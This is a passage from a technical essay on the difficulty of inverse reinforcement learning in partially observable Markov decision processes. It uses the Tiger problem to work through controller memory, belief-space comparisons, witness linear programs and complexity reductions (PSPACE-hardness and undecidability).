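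One bit of memory is enough there, and five nodes are enough for Tiger. The number of nodes can rise quickly even when only the probabilities change. Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the accuracy of listening in Tiger from 0.85 to 0.65, and the agent then had to wait until one side was five roars ahead instead of two. Counting from five behind to five ahead takes eleven nodes. They add that nobody knows a bound on the size of the optimal graph in terms of the problem's size.

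A result by Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, rules out a fixed amount of memory that would do for every POMDP. In their example, an object moves at random around a ring of $K$ positions, and the agent earns 1 at each step for naming its position correctly. The first reading gives the exact position. After that, the sensor gives the position with probability $q$ and otherwise only how far the object has just moved. An agent that remembers the last position can always work out the new one. If it has only $2^B$ memory states, and $2^B$ divides $K$, the best it can do falls short of the optimum by

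$$\frac{\gamma(1-q)}{1-\gamma}\Big(1 - \frac{2^B}{K}\Big).$$

With $\gamma = 0.75$, $q = 0.5$ and 32 memory states, the agent loses 0.75 out of a possible 4 on a ring of 64 positions, and about 1.45 on a ring of 1,024. No fixed amount of memory is enough for every ring, although each ring needs only a finite amount.

A small problem can also require unlimited memory. Suppose the tiger never moves, and after every action the agent hears a roar that comes from the tiger's side with probability 0.85. The agent can only guess "left" or "right", and a correct guess earns 1. Guessing affects neither the tiger nor the roars, so the optimal policy is to guess the side that has had more roars, or either side if the counts are equal.

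No finite controller can do this. Consider a controller with $N$ nodes after 0, 2, 4 and so on up to $2N$ roars from the left. These are $N+1$ cases, so at least two must end at the same node, say those with $2i$ and $2j$ roars, where $i < j$. If $2i+1$ roars from the right follow in both cases, the controller makes the same guess, because it started from the same node and received the same observations. But the right is now ahead by one in the first case and the left is still ahead in the second, so the guess is wrong in one of them, and both can happen.

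Limiting memory reduces the reward only slightly in this example. With a discount factor of 0.75, the optimal policy earns about 3.243, while a five-node controller that never records a lead of more than two earns about 3.234.

The optimal policy here is simple when stated in terms of beliefs: guess "left" whenever the probability of "left" is above one half. The agent needs the unlimited memory to keep the belief exact. Chatterjee and colleagues note that, in general, a policy may depend only on the current belief and still need infinite memory. Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, cite the possibly infinite size of the optimal policy as one reason POMDPs are so hard to solve.

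An agent that starts from a known belief has only finitely many possible histories at each step, so it can reach only countably many beliefs. Countable memory is therefore enough for an optimal policy that uses beliefs. *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) overstates the requirement in saying that such policies need uncountably infinite memory.

### Cutting off the future

Discounting is what keeps the cost of limited memory small. If no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, then everything the agent receives after the first $H$ steps adds or subtracts at most

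$$\gamma^H R_{\max} + \gamma^{H+1} R_{\max} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^H R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

An observer can use this bound without knowing the reward, because Choi and Kim's linear programs already include a limit $R_{\max}$ on its size.

For Tiger, with $R_{\max} = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.75$, the bound is $400 \times 0.75^H$. It first drops below 0.1 at $H = 29$, so ignoring everything after the 29th decision changes the value of any policy by less than 0.1. Comparing two policies involves two such errors, which add up if they have opposite signs, so the observer needs 32 decisions to get the difference right to within 0.1.

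The set of policies is now finite, and since a policy tree is also a finite state controller, some finite controller comes as close to the optimum as anyone likes. But a tree for 29 decisions has $2^{29} - 1$ nodes, or about 537 million. *My Brain is Full* (2013) describes optimal policies for general POMDPs as intractable even to store, and at this size it is easy to see why. The number of such trees is

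$$3^{2^{29}-1},$$

which has about 256 million digits.

Accepting a larger error hardly helps. An error of 10 would make the comparison useless, because it is more than five times the value of Tiger's optimal policy. Even that error requires 13 decisions, and the number of trees then has 3,909 digits. Halving the error adds only two or three decisions, but each extra decision squares the number of trees and then triples it.

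Limiting the agent to very few decisions can also change which behaviour is best. In Kaelbling and colleagues' undiscounted version of the tiger problem, an agent with two or three decisions left should always listen first, even if it is nearly certain where the tiger is. With four decisions left, it should open a door at once if it is sure enough.

Some of the trees are redundant whatever the reward is, because there is always an optimal policy that treats histories with the same belief alike. In Tiger, the belief depends only on one side's lead since the last opened door. Before the $k$-th decision, this lead can take $2k-1$ values, so a policy for 29 decisions needs 1 + 3 + 5 + ... + 57 = 841 entries instead of 537 million. That leaves $3^{841}$ policies, or about $10^{401}$. The number of policies no longer grows doubly exponentially, but it is still far too large to compare them one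 at a time.

This saving depends on the tiger staying in place while the agent listens, which makes the order of the roars irrelevant. If the tiger could move between roars, a recent roar would be stronger evidence than an old one, and far fewer histories would share a belief. In general, an observer who accepts a small error can make the number of policies finite, but that number is still enormous.

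Chatterjee and colleagues note that when rewards are discounted, the problem can be reduced to a finite number of steps, which gives an algorithm that approximates the optimal value to any accuracy. This reduction depends on the discount factor, and other objectives can behave very differently. Under a parity objective, an infinite run succeeds or fails depending on which states keep recurring. Chatterjee and colleagues cite problems with this objective where a policy with infinite memory succeeds with probability 1, but every policy with finite memory succeeds with probability 0. For long-run average reward, they prove that policies with finite memory can come arbitrarily close to the optimum.

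Cutting the tree off at a finite depth can work without discounting in special cases, but the depth may be very large. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) is about the probability of ever reaching a target in POMDPs where the current state, action and observation together determine the next state. For these POMDPs, the depth that guarantees a given accuracy is doubly exponential in the size of the problem, so the tree's size is triply exponential.

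### Does a finite POMDP have infinitely many policies?

Choi and Kim say the inverse problem is hard partly because a finite POMDP has infinitely many policies, while a finite MDP has finitely many. This is correct under their definitions. They define an MDP policy as a map from states to actions, so there are $|A|^{|S|}$ of them. For a POMDP, they allow any map from beliefs to actions, as well as controllers with any number of nodes, including infinitely many.

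The two definitions differ in what a policy may depend on, though. If an agent in an MDP may base its actions on everything it has seen, it too has uncountably many policies. Over four decisions in a version of Tiger where the tiger is visible, a policy that uses the whole sequence of tiger positions must choose an action in 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 cases. There are $3^{30}$ such policies, about 200 trillion, compared with 14 million policy trees when the tiger is hidden. Conversely, if a POMDP policy may use only the latest observation, a finite POMDP has finitely many deterministic policies. Allowing random choices makes the number uncountable in both models.

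The table compares the same kinds of policy in both models, for a discounted problem with no last step and without random choices.

| Kind of policy | How many, in either model | Includes an optimal policy if the state is visible? | Includes an optimal policy if the state is hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the latest state or observation | Finitely many | Always | Not always |
| Plans $H$ decisions and ignores the rest | Finitely many | Up to a small error | Up to a small error |
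| Finite state controller of any size | Countably many | Always | Not always, but some come arbitrarily close |
| Any rule from histories to actions | Uncountably many | Always | Always |

The models differ in how large a set of policies the observer must consider to be certain of including an optimal one. The first row is enough when the state is visible, but only the last row is guaranteed to be enough when the state is hidden, unless the observer accepts a small error.

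Put this way, Choi and Kim's point is sound, and it explains why nobody can check the expert's policy against every alternative one by one. It does not explain why the reward is hard to find, because an MDP can also have infinitely many alternative policies, and checking a short list of one-step changes is enough to cover them. Choi and Kim's other reason, that the expert's policy must do at least as well as the alternatives at every belief, does not depend on how we count policies.

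## Comparing policies at every belief

Which of two POMDP policies is better can depend on the agent's belief about the state, so a single number cannot rank them. In the five-node Tiger controller, starting at the first node is worth 1.93 wherever the tiger is. Starting at the node for "left ahead by one" is worth 6.52 if the tiger is on the left and −10.85 if it is on the right. The second start is better only if the agent puts the probability of "left" above about 0.74. Choi and Kim therefore require policies to be compared at every belief.

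Policies in an MDP can also cross in this way, with one better from state 1 and the other better from state 2. The observer can compare them state by state because the number of states is finite. Beliefs form a continuum, so the observer can't check them one by one and needs another way to compare the policies.

### Values as straight lines

A controller node's value at a belief is the average of its values in each state, weighted by the belief, so it is linear in the belief. In Tiger, plotting a node's value against the probability that the tiger is on the left gives a straight line from its value if the tiger is on the right to its value if the tiger is on the left. With three states, the beliefs form a triangle, and each node's value is a plane over it.

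An agent that can start at any node picks the one whose line is highest at its current belief, so the best value it can get is the upper edge of all the lines. Smallwood and Sondik showed in 1973 that the optimal value for a fixed number of decisions always has this shape. It has finitely many flat pieces and is convex, meaning it bends only upwards. Kaelbling and colleagues explain the shape by noting that an agent near a corner of the belief space is surer of the state than one in the middle, so it can choose better actions.

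Convexity also means that information received without a penalty or delay never lowers the agent's expected value. A roar moves the belief from 0.5 to either 0.85 or 0.15, and in both cases raises the agent's value from 1.93 to 3.91. But listening reduces the reward by 1 and delays everything else by a step, so the value before the roar is only 0.75 × 3.91 − 1 = 1.93.

When there is no last decision, the upper edge is still convex. It has finitely many pieces in the Tiger problem, but Kaelbling and colleagues warn that it may have infinitely many in other problems.

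### Tiger with a single decision

Suppose the agent cares only about its next reward, and let $b$ be the probability that the tiger is on the left. The expected reward of each action is then a straight line in $b$. Listening gives a flat line at −1. Opening the right door gives $110b - 100$, which rises from −100 at $b = 0$ to 10 at $b = 1$. Opening the left door gives the mirror image, which falls from 10 to −100.

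The rising line crosses the flat one where $110b - 100 = -1$, at $b = 0.9$. The agent therefore opens the right door at beliefs of 0.9 or more, opens the left door at 0.1 or less, and listens in between.

Each piece of the upper edge belongs to a whole plan, and different plans may share the same first action. The five two-decision plans that Kaelbling and colleagues keep for undiscounted Tiger differ only in what the agent does after the first roar. The boundaries between their pieces lie at 0.02, 0.39, 0.61 and 0.98.

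A plan whose line never reaches the upper edge is never the best choice, even if no single other plan is better at every belief. Suppose the reward for listening were −50 instead of −1. Its line would lie above the line for opening right when $b$ is below 0.45, and above the line for opening left when $b$ is above 0.55. But at every belief, opening the better of the two doors is worth at least −45, so the agent would never listen.

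### What the expert's choices reveal about the penalty

Now reverse the problem. The observer knows that listening costs 1 and the prize is 10, but not the penalty $P$ for opening the tiger's door. The expert, who still cares only about the next reward, listens at belief 0.85 and opens the right door at 0.97. These two choices give two inequalities:

$$-1 \ge 0.85 \times 10 - 0.15\,P, \qquad 0.97 \times 10 - 0.03\,P \ge -1.$$

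The first requires a penalty of at least 63.3, and the second, using the unrounded belief of 289/298, requires one of at most 354.2. The true value of 100 lies in this range, but so does 300. The range also depends on the assumed prize. With a prize of 5, the same behaviour would imply a penalty between 35 and about 194.

The range is different for an expert that plans ahead with a discount factor of 0.75. The next table shows what this expert earns from the start if it opens a door as soon as it has heard one, two or three more roars from one side than from the other.

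| Lead at which the agent opens | Value at the start | Value if $P = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| One roar | $12.29 - 0.257P$ | −13.43 |
| Two roars | $4.27 - 0.0233P$ | 1.93 |
| Three roars | $0.84 - 0.0024P$ | 0.60 |

Waiting longer makes the agent less sensitive to the penalty, because it opens the wrong door less often. The middle rule is the best of all policies from the start when $P$ is between about 34 and 164. An observer who wrongly assumed this expert looked only one step ahead would accept a penalty of 200, under which the expert would have waited for a third roar, and reject a penalty of 50, which fits the expert's behavior.

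Each of these comparisons is linear in the penalty because the belief and the rival policy are fixed. The observer can ignore beliefs that this expert never holds, such as 0.92.

### Checking every belief when the reward is known

If the observer wants to check every belief, the one-step argument for MDPs still applies, because a rival policy also begins each step at some belief. There are still finitely many actions, but the one-step inequalities must now hold at infinitely many beliefs.

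A finite controller has few departures to consider. Each departure is a new node that takes any one action and then, after each observation, moves to any existing node. A controller with $N$ nodes allows $|A|N^{|Z|}$ of these, which is 75 for Tiger's five-node controller. Choi and Kim reproduce a proof of Hansen's theorem that if a controller can be improved at any belief, then adding such nodes improves it at some belief. So the observer only needs to check whether any of the 75 new nodes beats all five old ones at some belief.

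Because the values are linear in the belief, a linear program can search the whole continuum for such a place. Kaelbling and colleagues use this one:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{maximise } \quad & \delta \\ \text{subject to } \quad & \sum_s b(s)\,\big[V_{\text{new}}(s) - V(n,s)\big] \ge \delta \quad \text{for every old node } n, \\ & b(s) \ge 0 \text{ for every } s, \qquad \sum_s b(s) = 1. \end{aligned}$$

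The unknowns are the belief $b$ and $\delta$, the new node's smallest lead over any old one. If the maximum $\delta$ is positive, the program has found a belief at which the new node beats all the old ones. Kaelbling and colleagues call such a belief a witness. Otherwise, no such belief exists. Tiger requires solving at most 75 small programs with three unknowns each.

At one of the 75 new nodes, the agent listens, then moves to "left ahead by one" after a roar from the left and to the start node after a roar from the right. The node's value is 3.37 if the tiger is on the left and −0.99 if it is on the right. The linear program shows that the node exceeds the best old node by the most when the probability that the tiger is on the left is about 0.736. At that belief, the new node's value is 2.22 and the best old node's is 1.93.

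So the five-node controller is not optimal at every belief, even under the true rewards. It is optimal for an agent that starts at a belief of 0.5, which never holds a belief of 0.736. The full graph that Kaelbling and colleagues computed for Tiger has extra nodes for beliefs like 0.736, and they trim these nodes when the agent starts at 0.5.

Requiring optimality at every belief can therefore be a mistake in IRL. An observer who required it of the five-node controller would reject the true rewards of −1, +10 and −100 but still accept a constant reward. Choi and Kim recognise this problem, which arises because the expert's controller lacks the nodes that would be useful only at beliefs it never reaches, and the observer cannot recover them.

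### When the reward is unknown too

The linear program above takes the node values as given, which requires a known reward. In IRL, those values are linear functions of the unknown rewards, and the program multiplies them by the unknown belief, giving products such as $b(\text{left}) \times R(\text{left}, \text{listen})$. The constraints are therefore linear in the belief or the reward when the other is fixed, but not in both together.

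The observer's problem is also harder, because the observer must find a reward for which no new node has a witness anywhere in the belief space. When the reward is known, one witness is enough to show that the controller can be improved.

Choi and Kim state the general condition as

$$V^{\pi_E}(n,b) \ge V^{\pi'}(n',b) \quad \text{for every } b \in \Delta_n,$$

for every node $n$ of the expert's controller and every node $n'$ of every other policy $\pi'$. Here $\Delta_n$ is the set of beliefs at which node $n$ is optimal. They describe this as infinitely many linear constraints on the reward. That is right if $\Delta_n$ is known, but the observer has only the controller, and $\Delta_n$ changes with the reward.

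Tiger with a single decision shows how it changes. For a penalty $P$ in the range found above, opening the right door is best from

$$b = \frac{P-1}{P+10}$$

up to 1. This region begins at 0.85 for a penalty of 63.3, at 0.9 for 100 and at 0.97 for 354. At a belief of 0.92, the agent should open the door if the penalty is below 127.5 and listen if it is above. An observer who does not know what the expert would do at 0.92 cannot tell which of the two inequalities to write down.

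Linear inequalities may not even be able to describe the resulting set of rewards. Suppose an agent makes a single decision and its controller has only two nodes, "open left" and "open right". The observer wants rewards under which, at every belief, opening at least one of the doors is as good as listening. Suppose also that listening earns 0 and the reward for opening a door does not depend on where the tiger is. Rewards of 1 for the right door and −3 for the left meet the requirement, as do the same rewards swapped. Their average, −1 for each door, does not, because the agent should then listen.

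If two rewards satisfy a linear inequality, their average does too. So no list of linear inequalities, even an infinite one, can hold for both of these rewards and fail for their average.

The problem becomes linear again if the observer knows which node the expert would choose at every belief. If the beliefs for each node form a region with flat sides and finitely many corners, the observer only has to compare values at the corners, because a linear function that is non-negative at every corner is non-negative throughout the region. For example, if the observer knows that an expert with a single decision switches from listening to opening at a belief of exactly 0.9, both actions must be equally good there, so the penalty must be 100.

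This method suits only very small problems. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the number of corners often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the belief space. But the method shows that a finite number of conditions can cover a continuum of beliefs, provided the observer knows enough about the expert.

### Requiring optimality only from the start

As in an MDP, an observer who knows where the expert starts can require only that no policy earns more from there than the expert's. The expert then has to act well only at reachable beliefs, those that can arise from the start under its own policy. There are countably many of these, and often very few. Choi and Kim count five for the optimal policy in Tiger. Rock Sample, in which a rover explores a small map and decides which rocks to sample, has 129 states and so a 128-dimensional belief space, but the policy they use as the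 expert reaches only 22 beliefs.

At a reachable belief, the observer knows which node the expert is using. Comparing that node with any fixed alternative gives an inequality that is linear in the reward, so the moving regions are no longer a problem.

The disadvantage is that these inequalities constrain the reward less. For the single-decision expert, the two beliefs of 0.85 and 0.97 only show that the penalty is between 63 and 354, while the full rule for all beliefs fixes it at 100. Observing the same expert from other starting beliefs would narrow the range. If the expert starts at 0.6 and hears one roar from the left, its belief rises to 0.895 and it still listens, so the penalty must be at least 94.5. If it starts at 0.62, the same roar raises its belief to 0.902 and it opens the door, so the penalty must be at most 102.7.

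An observer can sometimes find the relevant beliefs without knowing what the expert heard. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, studies an observer who sees the true state and the agent's final action over many trials. For each action, the observer computes how often each state was the true one, which Krishnamurthy calls the revealed posterior. In Tiger, the tiger would be on the left in 97% of the trials where the expert opened the right door, which matches the expert's belief when it opens that door.

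At each revealed posterior, the action taken must be worth at least as much as any other final action, which is again a linear inequality in the rewards. On its own, this inequality constrains the rewards only weakly. For Tiger, it requires only that the reward for finding the tiger be no higher than the reward for finding the prize. To learn how the agent trades the cost of more information against the cost of a mistake, Krishnamurthy compares its behaviour in at least two environments with different rewards. The result is a set of possible costs that explain the data equally well.

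Even for optimality from the start, checking single departures at the beliefs the expert reaches gives conditions that are necessary but not sufficient, as Choi and Kim say. A bad policy for Tiger shows why they are not sufficient. Suppose the penalty is only 10.5 and an expert always opens the right-hand door. The tiger goes behind a random door each time, so the expert's belief is always 0.5. The expert loses 0.25 per step on average, for a discounted total of −1.

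Departing from this policy once does not increase the reward. Opening the left door once earns the same, and listening once before returning to the right door gives −1.75. But an agent that always listens once and then opens the door away from the roar earns about 9.6. It does better because it changes two decisions together, and it makes the second at a belief of 0.85 or 0.15.

At a belief of 0.15, opening the right door has an expected immediate reward of −7.4, compared with 6.9 for the left, so checking the policies at that belief would have revealed the mistake. The expert never reaches that belief, but the better policy does. Even in Tiger, the rival policies together can reach infinitely many beliefs, because an agent can keep listening indefinitely.

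## How the difficulty of solving a POMDP carries over to learning its reward

An observer can check a candidate reward by solving the forward problem under it and seeing whether the best possible value is higher than the expert's, without going through the rival policies one at a time. This takes little computing time in an MDP but can take far too long in a POMDP. There is almost certainly no quicker check that works in general, because any such check could also be used to answer some very hard questions about POMDPs quickly.

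### Classes of difficulty

Complexity theorists compare problems by turning them into yes-or-no questions. For the forward problem, the question is whether a given POMDP has a policy worth at least some number $K$. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues note in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering this question.

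The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes, and EXP contains the problems solvable in exponential time. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time and memory.

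A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently converted into it. It is complete if it also belongs to the class.

P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, and PSPACE in EXP. P and EXP are known to differ, so an EXP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP or PSPACE, but most complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ. If they do, PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm either.

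### How hard the forward problem is

The table gives the complexity of the threshold question for several kinds of policy. All the results are worst-case and assume that the input lists every state and probability.

| Model and permitted policies | Number of steps | Threshold question |
|---|---|---|
| MDP, any policy | Fixed or unlimited | P-complete |
| POMDP, action depends only on the latest observation | Fixed | NP-complete |
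| POMDP without any observations | Fixed | NP-complete |
| POMDP, policies with a short description | Fixed | Between NP and PSPACE |
| POMDP, any policy | Fixed | PSPACE-complete |
| POMDP, same random mixture of actions at every step | Unlimited | NP-hard, in PSPACE |
| POMDP, any policy | Unlimited | Undecidable |

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) established the basic contrast between MDPs and POMDPs. It covers MDPs, POMDPs with unrestricted policies over a fixed number of steps, and POMDPs without observations. Bernstein and colleagues assume fewer steps than states when they restate the PSPACE result.

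Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that even an agent with unlimited time to prepare before the task most likely could not carry out an optimal policy using only polynomial time and memory during the task. This is a problem for IRL, which assumes that the expert follows an optimal policy.

*The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that solving a POMDP is NP$^{\text{PP}}$-complete when the policy must have a short description. Roughly, this means the problem can be solved by guessing a policy and then using a powerful counting procedure to evaluate it. Limiting the size of the policy therefore makes the problem easier, but probably doesn't bring it down to P.

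Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (1999) that the threshold question is undecidable when there is no last step, with or without discounting. A journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, followed in 2003. Rintanen's *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* traces the result to a question about probabilistic finite automata, which are machines that read a string of symbols and jump between states at random. No algorithm can always tell whether some string makes such a machine accept with a probability above a given threshold. Choosing a string is the same as choosing actions without seeing anything, so this is a question about a POMDP with no useful observations.

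Researchers still have to work around this limit, which Raskin (2026) gives as the background for a method that combines sampling, automata learning and model checking. The method produces finite state controllers with formal guarantees, provided that a finite machine can carry out the policy suggested by the samples.

### A logic puzzle inside a POMDP

To prove that POMDPs are hard, researchers convert puzzles already known to be hard into POMDPs. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, start from formulas such as

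$$(x \text{ or } y) \text{ and } (\text{not } x \text{ or } y) \text{ and } (x \text{ or not } y) \text{ and } (\text{not } x \text{ or not } y).$$

The puzzle is to set each variable to true or false so that every bracket contains at least one true entry. This small formula has no solution. Deciding whether a formula with many variables and three entries per bracket has a solution is NP-complete.

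In the corresponding POMDP, each appearance of a variable is a state. The agent sees only the variable's name and answers "true" or "false". If the answer makes the bracket true, the agent moves to the next bracket. If not, it moves to the next variable in the same bracket, or fails and earns 0 if none are left. If it gets through the last bracket, it earns 1.

An agent without memory gives the same answer every time it sees $x$. Its policy is therefore an assignment of truth values, and it earns 1 exactly when that assignment solves the puzzle. Every other policy earns 0, so finding a policy that does at least as well as the average policy is as hard as finding the best one.

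An agent with memory can give the same variable different values in different brackets. In the formula above, it can count the brackets and call $x$ true in those that contain "$x$" and false in those that contain "not $x$". It then earns 1 even though the formula has no solution.

The proof for agents with memory uses the hidden state to prevent this. Each run starts by drawing one variable and a value for it at random and storing both in the hidden state. The agent then sets some of the variables and chance sets the others, and the agent sees every value. If the stored variable receives a value other than the stored one, the run ends with no reward. Otherwise, the agent goes through the formula as before, and an answer that contradicts the stored value sends it to a state from which it earns nothing more. The agent doesn't know which of the $n$ variables is stored, so if it contradicts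 itself while going through the formula, it ends up in that state with probability at least $1/n$.

Recording the values of all $n$ variables would take $2^n$ states, about a million for 20 variables. Recording one variable and its value takes only 40. The POMDP can therefore stay small even though the agent has to remember the whole assignment. If the agent could see the state, it would know which variable was stored and could give false values for the rest without detection.

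Because chance sets some of the variables, the puzzle is now a game against a random opponent. Deciding whether the agent can win with probability above one half is PSPACE-complete. The problem remains PSPACE-hard even if the agent's highest achievable probability of winning is guaranteed to be either near one or near zero, so approximating that probability is hard too.

Suppose the game has 10 variables and the best chance of winning is either above 3/4 or below 1/4. Lusena and colleagues chain many copies of the game. With 200 copies, their bounds put the optimal value above 150 in the first case and at or below 70 in the second. An algorithm that always found a value of at least half the optimum would return more than 75 in the first case and no more than 70 in the second, so its result would show which case holds. The same argument works for any fixed fraction of the optimum, with or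 without discounting. Unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee such a fraction for every POMDP.

Lusena and colleagues note that fast algorithms may do very well on many POMDPs, but none can be guaranteed to do well on all of them.

Everything in these constructions is finite. The agent makes a fixed number of decisions from a known start, so it has finitely many policies and can reach finitely many beliefs. The difficulty therefore does not require infinitely many policies or comparing them over a continuum.

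### An expert who declines to enter

A short construction connects this to learning a reward. It adds a new starting state, which the expert can see, to any POMDP. The new state has two actions. Entering gives no reward and takes the expert to the start of the original POMDP. Leaving, which the expert chooses, gives a single reward of $c$ and ends the task.

The most the expert could have earned by entering is $\gamma V^*(b_0)$, where $V^*(b_0)$ is the optimal value of the POMDP from its starting belief. A candidate reward consists of $c$ and the rewards inside the POMDP, and it explains the expert's choice exactly when

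$$c \ge \gamma V^*(b_0).$$

Checking the reward means deciding whether any policy in the POMDP is worth more than $c/\gamma$, even though the expert's policy is very simple and the observer knows the whole environment and sees everything the expert does. This is the threshold question again, and the observer can set $c$ to match any threshold. This argument is derived here from the definitions, not taken from a published theorem.

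The POMDP behind the entrance can be a task with a fixed number of steps, even if the whole problem is discounted and has no last step. The task ends in a state that gives no further reward, and larger rewards at later steps cancel the discounting. Checking a reward in Choi and Kim's setting is therefore at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, and by Madani and colleagues' result it is undecidable when the POMDP behind the entrance can go on forever.

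With Tiger as the POMDP, the optimal value is 1.93, so leaving makes sense if $c$ is at least 1.45. Now suppose the observer knows the rewards for listening and for the prize, but not $c$ or the penalty for opening the tiger's door. The feasible set then consists of pairs of values for $c$ and the penalty, and its boundary depends on the optimal value at each penalty.

| Penalty | Best policy after entering | Smallest $c$ that explains leaving |
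|---|---|---|
| 20 | Open when one side is one roar ahead | 5.36 |
| 100 | Open when one side is two roars ahead | 1.45 |
| 200 | Open when one side is three roars ahead | 0.27 |

To find each point on the edge, the observer has to solve Tiger again with a different penalty. Each policy for Tiger also gives one linear inequality, because $c$ must be at least $\gamma$ times that policy's value. The feasible set contains the pairs that satisfy all of these inequalities. To show that a pair is not feasible, the observer has to find an inequality that the pair violates, which means finding a policy that would have earned more than leaving.

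If the environment behind the entrance were an MDP, the observer could replace this long list with Kim and colleagues' short linear program. Suppose an algorithm could write an equally short linear program for any POMDP in polynomial time. Since linear programs take only polynomial time to solve, the observer could insert a candidate reward and answer a PSPACE-complete question in polynomial time. So unless P = PSPACE, no such algorithm exists.

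### Comparing only with simple policies

The observer might instead assume that the expert could only have used a simple policy after entering. Leaving would then only have to be better than every simple policy, but checking this can still be hard.

Vlassis and colleagues prove this for nearly the simplest kind of policy, a "blind" random controller, which uses no observations or memory and draws its action from the same probabilities at every step. If the controller always had to take the same action, an algorithm could find the best one by trying each. Allowing random choices makes the problem NP-hard.

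The proof uses a network of points where each point has three neighbours. Each action names a point, and the state is the point named last. The agent receives a penalty whenever it names the same point again or one of its neighbours. Apart from a constant, the average penalty is the probability that two independent choices by the agent give the same point or neighbouring points. To keep the penalty low, the agent should spread its choices evenly over as many points as possible, with no two of them neighbours.

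Suppose there are six points in two groups of three, and each point's neighbours are the three points in the other group. Choosing evenly among all six gives a cost of 2/3, while choosing evenly within one group gives 1/3. In general, the lowest cost is $1/m$, where $m$ is the size of the largest set in which no two points are neighbours. Finding $m$ is NP-hard, so finding the probabilities that minimise the cost is NP-hard too.

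If an expert turns down such a task, checking whether any blind controller would have done better than leaving is also NP-hard. The check is decidable because it considers only a restricted class of controllers.

### What remains easy

Some questions about the reward stay easy, such as whether at least one reward explains the behaviour. The zero reward explains any behaviour, so an algorithm can return "yes" without using the POMDP.

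The problem can still be easy even if the zero reward is ruled out. In the leave-or-enter example, a program that favours large margins could set $c$ to $R_{\max}$ and every reward inside the POMDP to $-R_{\max}$. Leaving is then obviously best, so the observer has found a reward without solving the POMDP, but has learned only that the expert left.

The difficulty returns once the observer knows something about the reward. Suppose the observer knows every reward inside the POMDP and that the reward for leaving is at most 5. To tell whether any permitted $c$ explains the departure, the observer must now determine whether $\gamma V^*(b_0)$ is at most 5. Such knowledge would make the answer informative, since it excludes rewards that merely restate the behaviour.

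Grading rewards by how far the expert falls short of optimal, as Lazzati and colleagues propose for MDPs, would not help here. If leaving is not optimal, the shortfall is $\gamma V^*(b_0) - c$, which the observer cannot calculate without knowing the optimal value.

### Rewards on the edge of the feasible set

With discounting, the undecidable cases all lie exactly on the edge of the feasible set. The observer can approximate $V^*(b_0)$ as closely as desired by ignoring rewards beyond a long enough horizon. A close enough approximation confirms that the reward fits if $c$ is above $\gamma V^*(b_0)$ and rules the reward out if $c$ is below it. If the two are equal, the reward fits, but no such approximation can prove it, and no other algorithm can settle every case of this kind.

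Candidates near the edge, which is at about $c = 1.45008$ for Tiger, take longer to check. The general bound on rewards beyond the cut-off guarantees that planning 33 decisions ahead is enough to reject $c = 1.4$. Rejecting $c = 1.45$ may require planning 56 decisions ahead, with far more policy trees to consider.

Madani and colleagues state that their results extend to approximation. For discounted rewards, this cannot mean approximating the optimal value to within a fixed amount, because an algorithm can do that by ignoring rewards beyond a sufficiently distant time. Without discounting, even approximation can be undecidable. Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues prove this in *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2014) for an agent that must reach a target with probability 1 at the lowest expected total cost, when costs may be positive or negative whole numbers. If every cost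 is positive, an algorithm can approximate the lowest cost, but it may take doubly exponential time.

An observer learning a reward from real behaviour will rarely care whether a candidate reward is an exact borderline case. For discounted problems, the PSPACE result therefore matters more than undecidability, because it applies to tasks with a fixed number of steps and still holds when approximate solutions are allowed.

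Choi and Kim attribute the difficulty of both the forward and the inverse problem to the continuous belief space, but they don't prove that one problem can be converted into the other. The leave-or-enter construction supports their conclusion for checking a reward, although it suggests a different cause. A small POMDP can have exponentially many histories that require different actions, and in the worst case no efficient method can summarise them.

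### When the expert's task is easy

The leave-or-enter argument is weak because an expert who leaves because leaving is optimal must know that no policy would earn more. Determining this is the same hard problem that the observer faces, and a real expert could not solve it in the worst case either. One might hope that whenever an expert can act well with a reasonable amount of computation, an observer can also learn the reward with a reasonable amount.

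If public-key encryption is secure, there are environments in which the expert needs only polynomial time to act optimally, but no observer can learn a single bit of the reward in polynomial time. In public-key encryption, anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the private key. The known construction of such environments comes with an outline of the analysis, not a full formal proof.

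The expert knows the value of the bit $\alpha$, but the observer does not. At the start of each episode, the environment publishes two public keys and hides the private keys. The expert chooses two random messages and publishes them in encrypted form. The environment decrypts them and publishes one question about each message. Each question is whether the number of 1s at certain positions in the message is odd (1) or even (0).

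With probability one half, the environment chooses the questions so that the two answers differ. Otherwise it chooses them so that both answers are the opposite of $\alpha$. The expert then reveals one of its two messages. It earns 1 for revealing a message that it really encrypted, and another 1 if the answer for that message equals $\alpha$.

The expert's task is easy because it knows both messages. It can work out both answers and reveal the message whose answer is $\alpha$, if there is one. It earns 2 when the answers differ and 1 when they are the same, for an average of 1.5.

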